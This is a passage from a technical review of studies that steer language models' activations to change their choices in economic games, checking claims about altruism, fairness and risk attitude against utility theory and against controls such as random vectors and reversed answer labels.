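The responder's role in the ultimatum game partly tests whether the direction encodes altruism or fairness. An altruist has no reason to reject a low offer, so an altruistic responder should accept smaller offers. Zhang and colleagues asked the model for the smallest offer it would accept, and steering it toward generosity raised that minimum. They call this a shift in the "generous or fairness-oriented direction", but the increase fits fairness and is the opposite of what altruism predicts.

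Fan and colleagues do the opposite and count accepting an offer as altruism. Their Llama model accepted offers starting at about 30 tokens out of 100 by default, and at about 10 when they told it to be altruistic. A more altruistic responder therefore accepts smaller offers in their study but demands larger ones in the other.

The Fehr–Schmidt formula helps explain the conflict. A responder with envy parameter α accepts an offer of s tokens out of 100, up to an equal split, if

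s ≥ 100α / (1 + 2α)

With α = 0 the threshold is zero, so a purely selfish responder accepts any positive offer, just as an altruist does. A threshold of 10 corresponds to α = 0.125 and a threshold of 30 to α = 0.75. The threshold never exceeds 50, however large α is. In this theory, the altruistic persona made the model less envious, which is different from making it care more about the proposer. It may also have made the model more agreeable, since the "altruistic" answer was always "Accept".

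By this reasoning, Fan and colleagues also misdescribe their baseline, a model that starts accepting offers at 30, as slightly more altruistic than a perfectly rational human. A perfectly rational and selfish responder accepts almost any offer, which their own labels count as more altruistic. A model that rejects an offer of 20 gives up 20 tokens and deprives the proposer of 80.

Their probe results for the ultimatum game are also puzzling. Acceptance is the probe's positive class, so steering toward it should raise the probe score and lower the acceptance threshold. In the lottery, the average score moved in the expected direction as the switching point changed. In the ultimatum game, the average score instead rose with the target threshold, even though accepted offers scored higher than rejected ones at each target. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that the direction captures a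 preference, but they don't explain why a higher "altruism" score went with a more demanding responder.

The targets for this threshold ran from 30 to 60. A responder with a threshold of 60 would reject an offer of 55, which gives them more than half the money. No Fehr–Schmidt responder does this, because the guilt parameter β is below 1. Steering had diminishing effects at the extremes, so the model may not have reached the target of 60. If it did, the vector produced rejections that neither envy nor guilt explains.

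Zhang and colleagues' vector could plausibly encode a dislike of inequality or a preference for larger numbers. The table shows how positive steering would change the model's answer under each explanation. These predictions are derived from the games' rules, not taken from Zhang and colleagues.

| Question to the model | Altruism | Dislike of inequality | Larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of $100 do you give? | Up | Up, to at most 50 | Up |
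| How much of $100 do you keep? | Down | Down, to at least 50 | Up |
| What is the smallest offer you would accept? | Down | Up, to at most 50 | Up |
| What is the most the proposer may keep? | Up | Down, to at least 50 | Up |
| How much do you give if the recipient gets four times as much? | Up | Toward 20 | Up |

Zhang and colleagues asked how much the model gives, with and without the multiplier, and what it would accept, and all three answers went up. A preference for larger numbers predicts these results. So does a dislike of inequality, if the model's gifts with the multiplier started below $20 and ended below or just above it, but Zhang and colleagues don't compare those gifts with $20. The two questions about how much a player keeps would distinguish the explanations more clearly, because the fairer answer to them is a smaller number.

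### Gambles that no risk attitude justifies

Risk attitude also places limits on what a model should choose. In Fan and colleagues' lottery, a sure 50 tokens against a 50% chance of n, the switching point is n = 50 × 2^(1/(1−r)). Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r = 1 − ln 2 / ln(n/50)

Fan and colleagues report switching points without converting them to values of r. The conversion gives the following results, together with the sure amount that the same agent would value as highly as a 50% chance of 100 tokens:

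| Switching point n | Implied r | Sure amount equal to a 50% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 125 | 0.24 | 40 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 65 | −1.64 | 77 |
| 55 | −6.27 | 91 |
| 50 or less | None | None |

As n falls toward 50, r decreases without limit. When n is 50 or less, the gamble is dominated, so no utility function that rises with money is consistent with choosing it.

The formula still returns a value when n is below 50, but that value is misleading. For n = 20 it gives r = 1.76, which would normally indicate strong risk aversion, but an agent with r above 1 would refuse every gamble that might pay nothing, however large the prize. A researcher who converted switching points to r without checking for values below 50 could therefore report a reckless model as a very cautious one.

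Two of the reported results cross this limit. When Fan and colleagues told Llama that it slightly likes to take risks, it began to choose the gamble at a prize of about 20 tokens, where the average payout is 10. With probe steering, they lowered the switching point to as little as about 30, where the average payout is 15. No degree of risk-seeking justifies giving up a sure 50 tokens for either gamble, since even a win would pay less, though they describe the prompted behaviour as extreme risk-seeking. A person might still choose the gamble for excitement, but that would be a taste for gambling itself.

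The prompted model may have been playing a character who always gambles. The probe vector may have made the answer "Risky Option" more likely regardless of the prize, or made the model represent the prize as larger than it was. Fan and colleagues add the vector only to the last fifth of the tokens, most of which probably come after the prize. The vector is therefore somewhat more likely to have changed the answer directly than to have changed how the model represents the prize, although later tokens still carry information about the prize.

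A fair objection to this criticism of the probe is that weaker steering might still work through risk attitude. Fan and colleagues set target switching points and searched for the steering coefficient that would produce each one. The result at 30 shows only that their vector can force dominated choices.

The full curve of choices across prizes would help settle this. Suppose the unsteered model's log-odds of gambling are (n − 125)/10, and steering adds the same amount at every prize. Adding 4.5 moves the switching point from 125 to 80, which looks like a sensible change in risk attitude, and the model gambles about 5% of the time at a prize of 50. Adding 9.5 moves the switching point to 30 and raises that rate to 88%. The switching point moves at the same rate before and after it passes 50. If steering changed r instead, the switching point would slow down as it approached 50 and never pass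 it. Fan and colleagues recorded the coefficient needed for each target, so they could check for this slowdown without a new experiment.

Fan and colleagues also steered the same model with two SAE features. It switched at about 75 with moderate steering and at 65 to 70 with stronger steering, so its switching point stayed above 50, as it should. They conclude that the prompted model was more risk-taking than the steered one. A better description is that the steered model became risk-seeking, while the prompted model stopped comparing the options sensibly.

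The meaning of the two features is uncertain. One is labeled "Willing to take risks or make sacrifices for a goal" and the other "Executing potentially risky operations that require caution". The second label might as easily describe a careful agent. Fan and colleagues strengthened both features at once, so their results don't show which one made the model gamble.

### A choice that caution should not change

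Chen and colleagues tested directly for a similar failure. They gave Gemma a choice between two projects with identical risk but different net present values (what a project's future cash flows are worth today, minus its cost). Project Alpha's was $12 million and Project Beta's was $7 million, so even the most cautious investor should choose Alpha.

Gemma chose Alpha at every strength of steering with the risk-aversion feature, but eventually switched to Beta when prompted to be increasingly risk-averse. Steering and prompting also differed on a factual question about whether bond prices rise or fall when interest rates increase. Under steering, the model still answered correctly that they fall, but prompting it to be less risk-averse could lead it to the wrong answer.

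This is better evidence for a risk-aversion feature than a shift from shares to government bonds, because it shows what the feature does not affect. Chen and colleagues used coefficients from a representative prompt instead of recalibrating them for these questions, so the steering was probably strong enough to change an ordinary investment decision.

The test also provides some evidence against a bias toward one answer. In every investment prompt, the risky option was "1" and the safe option was "2". A feature that only made "2" more likely would look like caution in those prompts, but it would also have pushed Gemma toward Project Beta, which was "2". As with the puzzles, this evidence is limited because Gemma may have been much more certain about the projects than about the investments. A push that raised the probability of choosing a safe investment from 20% to 83% would lower a 99.9%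 probability of choosing Alpha only to 98%. Reporting log-odds would show whether steering had moved the preference at all.

Chen and colleagues attribute the errors under prompting to concept leakage, meaning changes in concepts other than risk aversion. When Gemma chose Beta, its features for Capital Budgeting and Cost of Capital were less active than before, and those for Hedging and Beta (here the measure of market risk) were more active. These changes accompanied the error but may not have caused it. To test this, researchers could restore the original activations of the Capital Budgeting features and check whether Gemma returned to Alpha.

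Gemma may instead have been acting out the instruction. The smaller project might seem like the more modest choice for a cautious person, and rising bond prices might seem like the more optimistic answer for a bold one. In that case, the prompt changed the role Gemma played, much as Fan and colleagues' persona seems to have done.

In both studies, prompting caused choices that no risk attitude justifies, while steering with sparse features did not at the strengths reported. An ordinary contrast vector for caution might also have avoided such choices, so these results don't show that sparse features are safer than other vectors.

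### Answer labels and late layers

Late-layer steering can favour an answer label directly, and a short calculation shows by how much. The last step of the computation scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the residual stream with that token's output vector. If u_A and u_B are the output vectors for "A" and "B", adding c·v just before this step changes the log-odds of "A" over "B" by approximately

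c · (u_A − u_B) · v

This calculation ignores the rescaling that models apply before the last step. A vector that lies along u_A − u_B changes the answer without affecting how the model assesses the gamble. The calculation would be a useful check on Zhu and colleagues' vectors, which act close to the output. It is less informative for a vector added at a middle layer, because many later layers transform it before the output.

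Changing the answer labels is a more general test. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares steering effects across four answer formats. From each effect, it subtracts the effect of a random vector of the same length, then divides the difference by how much it varies between test items. The average standardised effects were 4.94 with the labels in their original arrangement, 0.00 with the labels reversed, 5.49 when the model answered directly and 4.71 with opaque labels.

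The large effects with direct answers and opaque labels suggest that the vectors encoded the meaning of an answer and not just its label. The vectors probably also favoured the label from the original arrangement, which would explain the zero effect after the reversal. The two effects would add up in the original arrangement and cancel when the labels were reversed. A vector can therefore encode the intended trait and still give misleading results if every prompt uses the same label arrangement.

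Fan and colleagues always list the safe option first, and Chen and colleagues always list the risky option first, so a direction that seems to encode risk attitude could instead encode a preference for one label. Running each choice in both orders and averaging the results would remove most of this problem. If steering adds m to the log-odds of the gamble because of its meaning and l because of its label, the shift is m + l in one order and m − l in the other, and their average is m. Gilg and colleagues used both orders, so their evidence that a direction tracks preferences is stronger in this respect.

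### Random vectors and average effects

Adding any large vector to the residual stream may disrupt the model and change its answer. In a choice between two options, disruption tends to push the probabilities toward 50%. A model that gambled 5% of the time might then gamble 40% of the time, which looks like an increase in risk tolerance. Steering in both directions is a partial safeguard, because disruption should have a similar effect whether c is positive or negative. But a random vector can overlap slightly with a direction that affects the choice, and then reversing the vector reverses the effect.

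Comparing a steering vector with many random vectors of the same length shows how large an effect to expect by chance. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Random vectors alone could change F1, a measure of classification accuracy, by a large amount. In several conditions, the chosen steering vector did not clearly stand out from 20 random ones at the same layer and strength. For one model, CheXOne, this was true of all three kinds of vector tested.

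The result comes from medical image models, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in economic games, but it does show that a visible change after steering is not enough to establish that the particular direction matters. Kocielnik and colleagues' choice-based vectors for risk had effects far outside the range produced by random vectors. Fan and colleagues' detailed list of controls includes identical prompts and fixed random seeds, but no random vector. They could control the switching point precisely, so disruption alone is unlikely to explain their results. Random vectors would still show how much of the movement requires the probe's particular direction.

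For the dictator game, Zhang and colleagues compared their patched features with a random set of the same size, but this comparison doesn't cover the steering vector. A suitable control would replace that vector at each layer with a random vector of the same length, then measure gifts in all the games.

An average effect can also hide failures on individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures the share of test items on which steering moves the answer the wrong way. Suppose steering raises the log-odds of the desired answer by 3 on 70 prompts and lowers it by 2 on 30 others. The average change is an increase of 1.5, even though steering backfires on 30% of the prompts.

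Most results for economic games don't allow this calculation. Fan and colleagues' 40 "agents" at each prize differ only in their random seeds, so they don't show whether the vector would have the same effect if the prompt worded the lottery differently. Measuring that would require wording the same lottery in many ways and reporting the change in log-odds for each.

### Many vectors with the same effect

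Even a vector that works on every prompt may not be the model's own direction for a trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors can have the same effect on a model's output. For small pushes, the output after steering is approximately

output ≈ original output + c · Jv

where J is a matrix of numbers describing how sensitive each output is to each entry of the residual stream. If some other vector w satisfies Jw = 0, then J(v + w) = Jv, so v and v + w produce the same output.

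If a residual stream had only two entries, and the log-odds of a generous gift depended only on the first, steering with (1, 0) or (1, 5) would change those log-odds by the same amount, although the vectors point in very different directions. Nobody could tell from the gifts which vector the model uses to represent generosity.

This argument is sound but limited, because the equation is an approximation that becomes less accurate as c increases. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector w that has no effect in the dictator game may have one in the trust game. In general, v and v + w are indistinguishable only if w has no effect on any prompt.

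Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including politeness and agreeableness. They added a random vector of length one, at right angles to the steering vector, and measured how much the trait scores of the outputs changed. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. However, they did not rescale the steering vector. If its length was much greater than one, the test mainly shows that adding a small random vector changes little.

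They also compared contrast vectors with vectors from a method that finds the direction along which activations vary most. The two vectors for a trait were often nearly at right angles, yet their effects never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. In the most striking case, two sentiment vectors for Llama pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine similarity of −0.54), but their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

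Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret this as evidence that very different vectors can be equivalent. But the outputs could also be similar because neither vector had much effect at the strengths they used. Ruling this out would require showing that each vector changed sentiment substantially compared with no steering. The theoretical argument is therefore more convincing than these comparisons.

In economic games, therefore, successful steering in a single task is weak evidence of which direction represents the trait. Zhu and colleagues' two choice-based vectors were only moderately correlated, but both made Gemma more willing to gamble. We would expect this if each vector contained the component that affects the choice, along with other components that don't.

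Tasks that link the trait to the answer in different ways can rule out some explanations. For example, a vector for generosity and a vector for larger numbers could produce the same gift when the answer is the amount given. When the answer is the amount kept, the generosity vector would lower it and the larger-number vector would raise it.

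## Whether the directions show stable preferences

If a model has a stable preference, its choices must fit one utility function, stay the same when the prompt is reworded, and show the same preference in other tasks. A direction represents that preference only if the model also uses the same internal representation in each task. A model could instead behave consistently by applying a separate rule to each task, and then a direction found in one task would reveal little about the others.

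### The dictator vector in other games

In the widest test of transfer for social preference, Zhang and colleagues took their generous–selfish vector from the dictator game and added it while Llama-3.1-8B played the trust, ultimatum and public goods games. Llama generally made larger offers, contributions and investments at c = 1 and smaller ones at c = −1. Its average investment in the trust game ranged from 2.8% to 43.2% of its money between the two settings.

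The vector's effect is therefore not tied to the wording of the dictator game, since the trust game prompt doesn't mention dividing money and adds the chance that the other player will send some back. But the experimenter adds the vector in both games, so the change in Llama's investments doesn't show that the same features determine how much it sends without steering.

Llama's unsteered choices in the two games are hard to reconcile. It gave away 46.4% on average as a dictator but sent only 16.4% as an investor. Suppose the investor sends s dollars and expects nothing back, and the other player starts with nothing, since the prompt mentions no money of their own. The investor then has 100 − s dollars and the other player has 3s. For s up to 25, the Fehr–Schmidt utility is

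U = (100 − s) − β(100 − 4s)

Each dollar sent, up to $25, changes utility by 4β − 1, so sending money raises utility whenever β is above 0.25. A dictator who gives half has a β of at least 0.5 and should therefore send at least $25. Expecting some money back doesn't lower this minimum.

The conflict remains even though the averages could hide a mixture of choices. If Llama gives half about 93% of the time as a dictator and nothing otherwise, its average investment should still be at least 23%. Altruism fits even worse, because an altruist who gives away dollars one for one should be eager to send everything when the experimenter triples the amount sent.

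Zhang and colleagues also varied the price of giving, which is a cleaner test because little changes except the arithmetic. If the recipient gets m dollars for every dollar given, a dictator who gives x dollars ends up ahead by 100 − (1 + m)x. A Fehr–Schmidt dictator gives nothing if β is below 1/(1 + m), and otherwise gives 100/(1 + m), which makes the payoffs equal.

| Recipient gets, per dollar given up | Gives only if β is above | Gift that makes the players equal |
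|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 0.91 | $91 |
| $0.25 | 0.80 | $80 |
| $0.50 | 0.67 | $67 |
| $1 | 0.50 | $50 |
| $2 | 0.33 | $33 |
| $4 | 0.20 | $20 |
| $10 | 0.09 | $9 |

An agent with β = 0.7 should give nothing in the first two rows, $67 in the third, and less in each row after that. Zhang and colleagues report that positive steering made Llama more generous at multipliers of 0.25 and 4, with similar results at 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 10. But a model that already gives half at a multiplier of 1 should also give the equalising amount at 2, 4 and 10, so raising β should not change its gifts at those multipliers. If steering did raise them, either Llama was giving less than its β implied before steering, or steering changed something other than β.

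Researchers could test whether the two games share a representation by selecting features in the trust game without using the dictator game, then checking how many match those found in the dictator game and whether setting them to zero changes unsteered investments. The evidence on risk gives some reason to expect little overlap, since the features that predict risky betting and Kocielnik and colleagues' choice-based vectors were both largely specific to one task.

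### Money without another person

Steering with a purely social direction should not change the answers in Zhang and colleagues' two investment tasks, where only the investor gains or loses. They plot the answers under steering but don't state which way the answers moved. They included the tasks because risk, time and social preferences are correlated across people, but that correlation doesn't imply that becoming more generous would change a person's attitude to risk.

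In the risk task, a change in the amount invested, such as from $30 to $40, also can't measure a change in r. The asset pays double or nothing with equal probability, so an investor who puts in x dollars ends up with either 100 + x or 100 − x, which averages $100 whatever x is. Anyone with r above zero should therefore put in nothing, anyone with r below zero should put in everything, and a risk-neutral investor is indifferent between all amounts.

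Leng and Nguyen studied the same question using risk preferences in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2025). They trained a sparse linear probe on prompts that elicit risk-averse or risk-seeking answers and found one direction, which they call a risk axis, that reliably ordered several models' lottery choices. Steering along this axis changed those choices as intended.

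Steering toward risk seeking also lowered the models' implied discount rate, the extra return an agent demands for waiting. An agent that values $100 today and $120 in a year equally has a discount rate of 20%. Steering toward risk aversion raised the rate, making the models less patient. Leng and Nguyen say that people usually show the opposite correlation, with more risk-averse people being more patient. The full title of their 2025 abstract nevertheless ends with "Mirrors Human Biases", though Leng (2026) dropped those words from the title of a later talk on the work.

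A genuine risk attitude could explain this link, because a delayed payment may never arrive and a bolder agent would worry about that less. But there could be a simpler explanation, because the bold answer and the patient answer both usually contain the larger sum. The bold answer is $100 with some probability instead of a sure $50, and the patient answer is $120 later instead of $100 now. A direction that only pushed the model toward the larger sum would produce both effects.

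Questions about paying money would distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the model must pay either $100 today or $120 in a year. Lower discounting favours paying $100 now, while an attraction to larger sums favours paying $120 later.

Steering along the risk axis had only a weak effect in the dictator game, and the effect varied by model. Leng and Nguyen conclude that models represent social preferences largely separately from risk. If so, any large effect of Zhang and colleagues' vector on the investment tasks would suggest that the vector contains more than social preference.

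### From lotteries to everyday risks

Zhu and colleagues tested whether steering Gemma-2-9B with their risk vectors affects more than choices between gambles. They had Gemma rate 150 real-world activities from 1 (not at all risky) to 7 (extremely risky). The list included bungee jumping, betting on horses, heavy drinking and passing off someone else's work as one's own. Every method changed the ratings, and the vector from the chain of 3,000 choices had a larger effect in both directions than the two alternatives.

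Zhu and colleagues also had Gemma complete sentences that began "I think" and named one of the activities. It used phrases such as "slightly risky" and "a minor offense" more often with positive steering, and more disapproving phrases, such as "never right", with negative steering. In one example, the completion about riding a motorcycle included "very exhilarating" under positive steering and "not for everyone" under negative steering.

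These results go well beyond lotteries, but they don't show that a single vector transfers. Zhu and colleagues fitted a separate vector at each layer and used the layer that worked best for each type of test. For the chain-based vectors, they used layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for ratings. They used the final layer for free text. They suggest that perception may come before decision in the model, as it does in people. The best layers could also differ if the model used unrelated representations for the two tasks. A more direct test of transfer would be to steer at layer 8 while the model chose between gambles and report that effect on its own.

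Judging an activity as less risky is also different from tolerating more risk. Two people may agree that a motorcycle is dangerous but disagree about whether to ride one. The lotteries state their odds, so a change in perceived danger shouldn't affect those choices unless the model distorts the odds. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, steering changed the ratings strongly but had a negligible effect on choices. However, that model always chose the gamble, which may have hidden a change.

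The vectors might also change how much Gemma approves of activities in general. "Slightly unethical" is a milder moral judgement than "absolutely wrong", however risky the activity is. Zhu and colleagues' list spans ethical, financial, health, sporting and social risks, so results for each domain could help distinguish these effects. A vector for risk should affect ratings of both bungee jumping and cheating, while one for moral disapproval should mainly affect ratings of cheating. Activities that are wrong but carry no risk would be a useful control.

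### One utility function for unsteered choices

The steering results would be easier to interpret if the models had consistent preferences before steering. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested this for risk in twelve models, including proprietary frontier models. Each prompt listed assets with their expected returns and standard deviations, such as 5% and 10% for one asset and 12% and 20% for another, and the model chose one by answering with a single letter.

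For open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the strength of preference from the logits, the scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities. At the usual sampling temperature, the gap between the logits for "A" and "B" is the log-odds of choosing A over B. This gap therefore serves as a measure of the difference in utility, which researchers normally have to infer from many choices. For proprietary models, they estimated the strength of preference from repeated answers.

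The models' rankings of assets were almost perfectly consistent. If a model preferred asset A to B and B to C, it nearly always preferred A to C. The models favoured higher returns and lower risk, and responded smoothly to gradual changes in either. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees.

The strength of their preferences was less stable. It could change when Buchanan and Foster moved an asset to another position in the list, or added a third asset that was strictly worse than one of the others. For example, if reordering the list lowers the log-odds of choosing A from 2 to 0.5, the model still prefers A, but the probability of choosing it falls from 88% to 62%. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the ordering of options is relatively stable but the strength of preference is not, and that this instability shows in choices only when the options are nearly equal in value.

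Most steering experiments measure this region. In the earlier example, the model's log-odds of choosing Fan and colleagues' gamble are (n − 125)/10. If moving the gamble to a different position added 1 to the log-odds, the switching point would fall from 125 to 115 and the implied r from 0.24 to 0.17. An experimenter could mistake this effect of position for a small change in risk attitude.

These results are much more favourable than those of Tak and colleagues, who found that models often broke basic axioms when they answered without written reasoning. One likely reason is that Buchanan and Foster's prompts state each asset's return and risk, so the model doesn't have to work them out from prizes and odds. A model could satisfy their tests with a simple rule that subtracts a multiple of the risk from the return. That rule is a valid utility function for these assets, but it may not predict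 what the model does in a lottery or a balloon task.

A single number may also leave out much of how models respond to risk. *Behavioural Signatures* (2026) reports that models in interactive settings differ in their baseline willingness to take risks, in which risk signals they respond to, and in how flexibly they adjust. Two models with the same r in a static choice could therefore behave quite differently as a situation changes.

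### Fitting fairness and patience

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied social preferences by fitting the Fehr–Schmidt function to nine open-weight models in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a staff working paper from the US Federal Reserve Board. Palmer, whose results with control vectors were discussed earlier, is a co-author. In their dictator game, the model offers the other player a share p of the money and keeps everything if the other player refuses.

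Because a model doesn't always make the same offer, they added random variation. With v(p) as the Fehr–Schmidt utility of an offer, the probability of making it is proportional to

e^(v(p)/λ)

where a larger λ means noisier choices. For Phi 4, a model from Microsoft with 14 billion parameters, their estimates imply that an offer of 40% is about half as likely as an equal split, and an offer of nothing is about 4% as likely.

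Cook and colleagues report the parameters as logarithms and swap the usual letters. In the usual notation and scale, the guilt parameter β is between about 1.5 and 3.7 in eight of the nine fitted models and only 0.17 in the ninth, Llama 4 Maverick. For people, they cite values of about 0.42 and 0.49 for the two inequality parameters. They conclude that every fitted model except Maverick shows notably stronger inequality aversion than people do. They couldn't fit Gemma 3 because it always offered nothing.

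The high estimates are hard to take literally, since all eight exceed Fehr and Schmidt's limit of 1. An agent with OLMo 2's β of 3.7 would prefer to destroy a dollar of its own money when it is ahead, because each dollar of lead lowers its utility as much as losing $3.70 would. A game in which the model can destroy some of its own money would test whether it behaves this way.

A more likely explanation is that the dictator game reveals little about the size of β. Every value above 0.5 makes an equal split the best offer, so only the spread of offers around one half can distinguish a β of 0.6 from a β of 3. A model that has learned to answer "half" with little variation would get a high β even if it placed no value on equality.

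Cook and colleagues argue that the preferences are consistent because the share offered doesn't depend on how much money there is to divide. This is evidence of regularity, but a fixed rule of offering half would produce the same pattern. They also acknowledge that the Fehr–Schmidt function can rationalise essentially any behaviour in this game. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of a preference unless the same parameters also predict choices in another game.

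A more demanding task measured patience. The model receives an unemployment benefit each day and a wage offer. It can accept the wage permanently or wait for a better offer. The lowest wage it accepts implies a discount factor, the value it places today on a dollar in the next period. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted wages below the benefit, which no degree of impatience justifies, since waiting pays more from the first day.

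Where Cook and colleagues could estimate a discount factor, it averaged between 0.2 and 0.8 in most cases. A factor of 0.8 from one day to the next implies far more impatience than people normally show. The estimates also varied widely for the same model and prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3.

The estimated factor also depended on the prompt's wording. It was 0.46 higher for Mistral Small 3.1 and 0.38 lower for Phi 4 when the prompt described a job search than when it described a mathematically equivalent problem about selling a financial asset. For several models, including Phi 4, the estimate also changed with the average wage or the size of the benefit. A fixed preference for sooner money should not depend on any of these, so the estimates probably describe how a model handles a particular problem.

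### The same payoffs in different words

Cook and colleagues also described the dictator game from different perspectives. In one prompt, the model divides the money with the user. In another, it is told, "You are Player A", and divides the money with Player B. The payoffs are identical. According to their regression estimates, switching from the first prompt to the second raised Mistral Small 3.1's offer from about 16% to 44% and Mistral Small 3.2's from about 29% to 51%. Llama 4 Maverick's offer fell from about 20% to 2%. OLMo 2 offered about half under both prompts.

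This is strong evidence against a single β in three of these four models. A model might reasonably treat a user and a "Player B" differently, but then its social preference depends on the recipient, and a vector found with one kind of recipient may not describe its behaviour with another.

Several models offered almost nothing in a third version, where they advised Player A. That result is less informative because the prompt also includes a reminder that Player A wants as many points as possible, and a model can follow that instruction without any change in its preferences.

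Cook and colleagues then masked the game by changing its economic setting. In one version, a currency trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount p. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The trader therefore gains nothing by offering a discount, just as the dictator gains nothing by giving. Other versions involve selling Japanese yen to someone the user knows or reducing a tenant's rent as a landlord.

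Masking generally shifted the models toward self-interest. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the currency-trader and yen versions, and OLMo 2 went from offering about half in the original game to about 6% in one of the rent versions. Phi 4 offered only 6% to 16% in the rent versions, but still offered a discount of about 53% in one set of yen prompts. Gemma 3 moved the other way, from nothing in the original game to about 13% in the rent versions.

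These results don't necessarily mean that masking removed a preference for fairness. As Cook and colleagues note, people too give less as social distance grows, and an institutional buyer is a more distant recipient than another player. Most of the masked prompts also ask the model to advise someone else, and a considerate adviser might protect a client's money while being generous with their own.

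One comparison avoids most of these problems. Two yen prompts differ almost only in whether the buyer is the user's best friend or an acquaintance. Across five models, this difference changed the recommended discount by at most about two percentage points. A model that weighed the buyer's welfare would probably recommend a larger discount for a best friend. The discounts seem to have depended much more on the type of transaction than on who would benefit.

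Zhang and colleagues cite other behavioural studies in which models' prosocial behaviour changed with the prompt and the complexity of the task, including *Benevolent Dictators?* by Einwiller and colleagues (2025). These findings limit how far any result from a single dictator-game prompt generalises, with or without steering.

### A preference, a role or a learned norm

The behaviour and the steering effects have at least three possible explanations. The model might have a preference that it applies across tasks. It might be playing a role that the prompt or the steering vector makes more likely. Or it might recognise a familiar kind of game and give the answer it has learned to associate with such games.

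The strongest evidence for stable preferences comes from choices about risk. In Buchanan and Foster's study, models with no assigned role ranked assets consistently and were risk-averse across many different returns and standard deviations. Gilg and colleagues' probe predicted Gemma's preferences between tasks on topics absent from the probe's training data, which would be surprising if Gemma followed a separate rule for each topic. Zhang and colleagues' results add some support for a stable social preference, since the same vector affected choices in games with different rules.

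However, nobody has shown that a single direction explains this consistency for risk or giving. Buchanan and Foster measured logits without looking for a direction in the residual stream, and the steering studies mostly didn't test whether their models' unsteered choices were consistent. A useful experiment would find a direction from a model's choices between assets, then test whether the direction predicts and controls the same model's choices between lotteries, with the sure option in both positions.

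Instructions change the models' behaviour easily, which suggests that the directions reflect a role rather than a stable preference. The single word "selfish" more than halved Llama's average gift, and telling Gemma to be evil reversed how Gilg and colleagues' probe scored harmful and harmless tasks. Bigelow and colleagues account for steering in a similar way, as making a persona more likely. If so, a vector from a generous persona could transfer between games simply because a generous character is generous in all of them.

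But a detailed character doesn't always change a model's choices. Cook and colleagues gave seven models personas from a dataset of fictional Americans, with details such as age, occupation and home town. The persona explained less than 6% of the variation in dictator game offers in six of the models, though it explained about 65% in Gemma 3. The models often kept the equal split and justified it in the character's voice. A model playing an accountant offered 45%, close to equal, and cited professional values.

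The difference may be that "selfish" names the behaviour the experimenter wants, while "accountant" leaves the model to infer it. Liu, Tang and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025), found a similar limit for risk, where models made reasonable choices for an assigned persona in simple settings but did worse in more complex ones. Role-playing can therefore explain the effects of direct instructions fairly well, but not why so many different characters offer close to half.

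A learned norm explains that better, and the models' written justifications are some evidence for it. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by citing game theory, "where offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Gemma 3 justified a minimal offer by writing that it was "betting you'll accept something rather than nothing". Both arguments fit the ultimatum game, but in Cook and colleagues' game the proposer keeps all the money if the other player refuses, and so has no reason to seek acceptance.

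The models seem to have applied reasoning from the wrong version of a well-known type of experiment. A written justification may not reflect what determined the number, but the mistake is hard to explain if the model was only weighing its own payoff against the other player's. A norm could also explain why Llama gives almost half when prompted to "divide" money but much less when prompted to choose how much to "send", since equal division is a familiar answer to the first request and the second has no obvious answer.

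*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment* (2026) provides similar evidence for risk by comparing models' bids in a risky game with their bids in controlled variants of it. The models looked human-like in the original game but often behaved in a more calculating, rational way in the variants. Prompts that encouraged human-like answers often lowered the bids but left most of the underlying response patterns unchanged. These results are consistent with models having learned the typical human answer to the original game without learning the attitude behind it.

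The norm explanation doesn't easily explain some of the masking results. Phi 4's 53% discount in the yen prompts is hard to attribute to recognising the dictator game, because those prompts don't mention players or a pot of money. The discount might reflect a real preference for equal outcomes, or a tendency to answer near 0.5 when asked for a number between zero and one. Phi 4's low offers in the rent versions are evidence against a general preference for equality.

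A better masked game would keep the recipient and the model's role the same and change only the familiar wording. For example, the model could receive $100 and choose between several lists of payments to itself and a stranger, without the words "divide", "player" or "offer". A model with a stable preference should choose the same split as in the ordinary dictator game, while a model following a norm tied to the familiar wording should choose a different one. Adding a selfish persona to both versions would show whether the persona has the same effect without the familiar wording.

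To help distinguish explanations that predict the same choices, researchers could remove the altruism direction from the model's activations in unsteered runs of both versions. If gifts fell by a similar amount in each, this would suggest that the model uses the direction whenever another person's money is at stake. If they fell only in the familiar version, the direction would be part of how the model responds to a dictator game.

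Whether a norm counts as a preference depends partly on how widely it applies. People also learn norms of fairness, and economists still describe someone as having a social preference if those norms consistently guide their choices. A model that learned from human text to value equal outcomes could have a preference in the same sense. This is harder to say of most models tested here, because their generosity changes with the wording even when everyone's payoffs stay the same.

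## Adjusting a model toward human risk and giving profiles

A model whose generosity changes with the wording may still be useful for simulating people if researchers can adjust its choices to match a human profile. A human profile is the distribution of choices, or of fitted preference parameters, in a human population. A researcher first measures people and the unsteered model on the same task, then searches for the steering coefficient c that makes the model's choices match the people's. Finally, the researcher keeps c fixed and tests the model on tasks not used in the search, because a good match on the original task shows only that the search worked.

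### Searching for a coefficient

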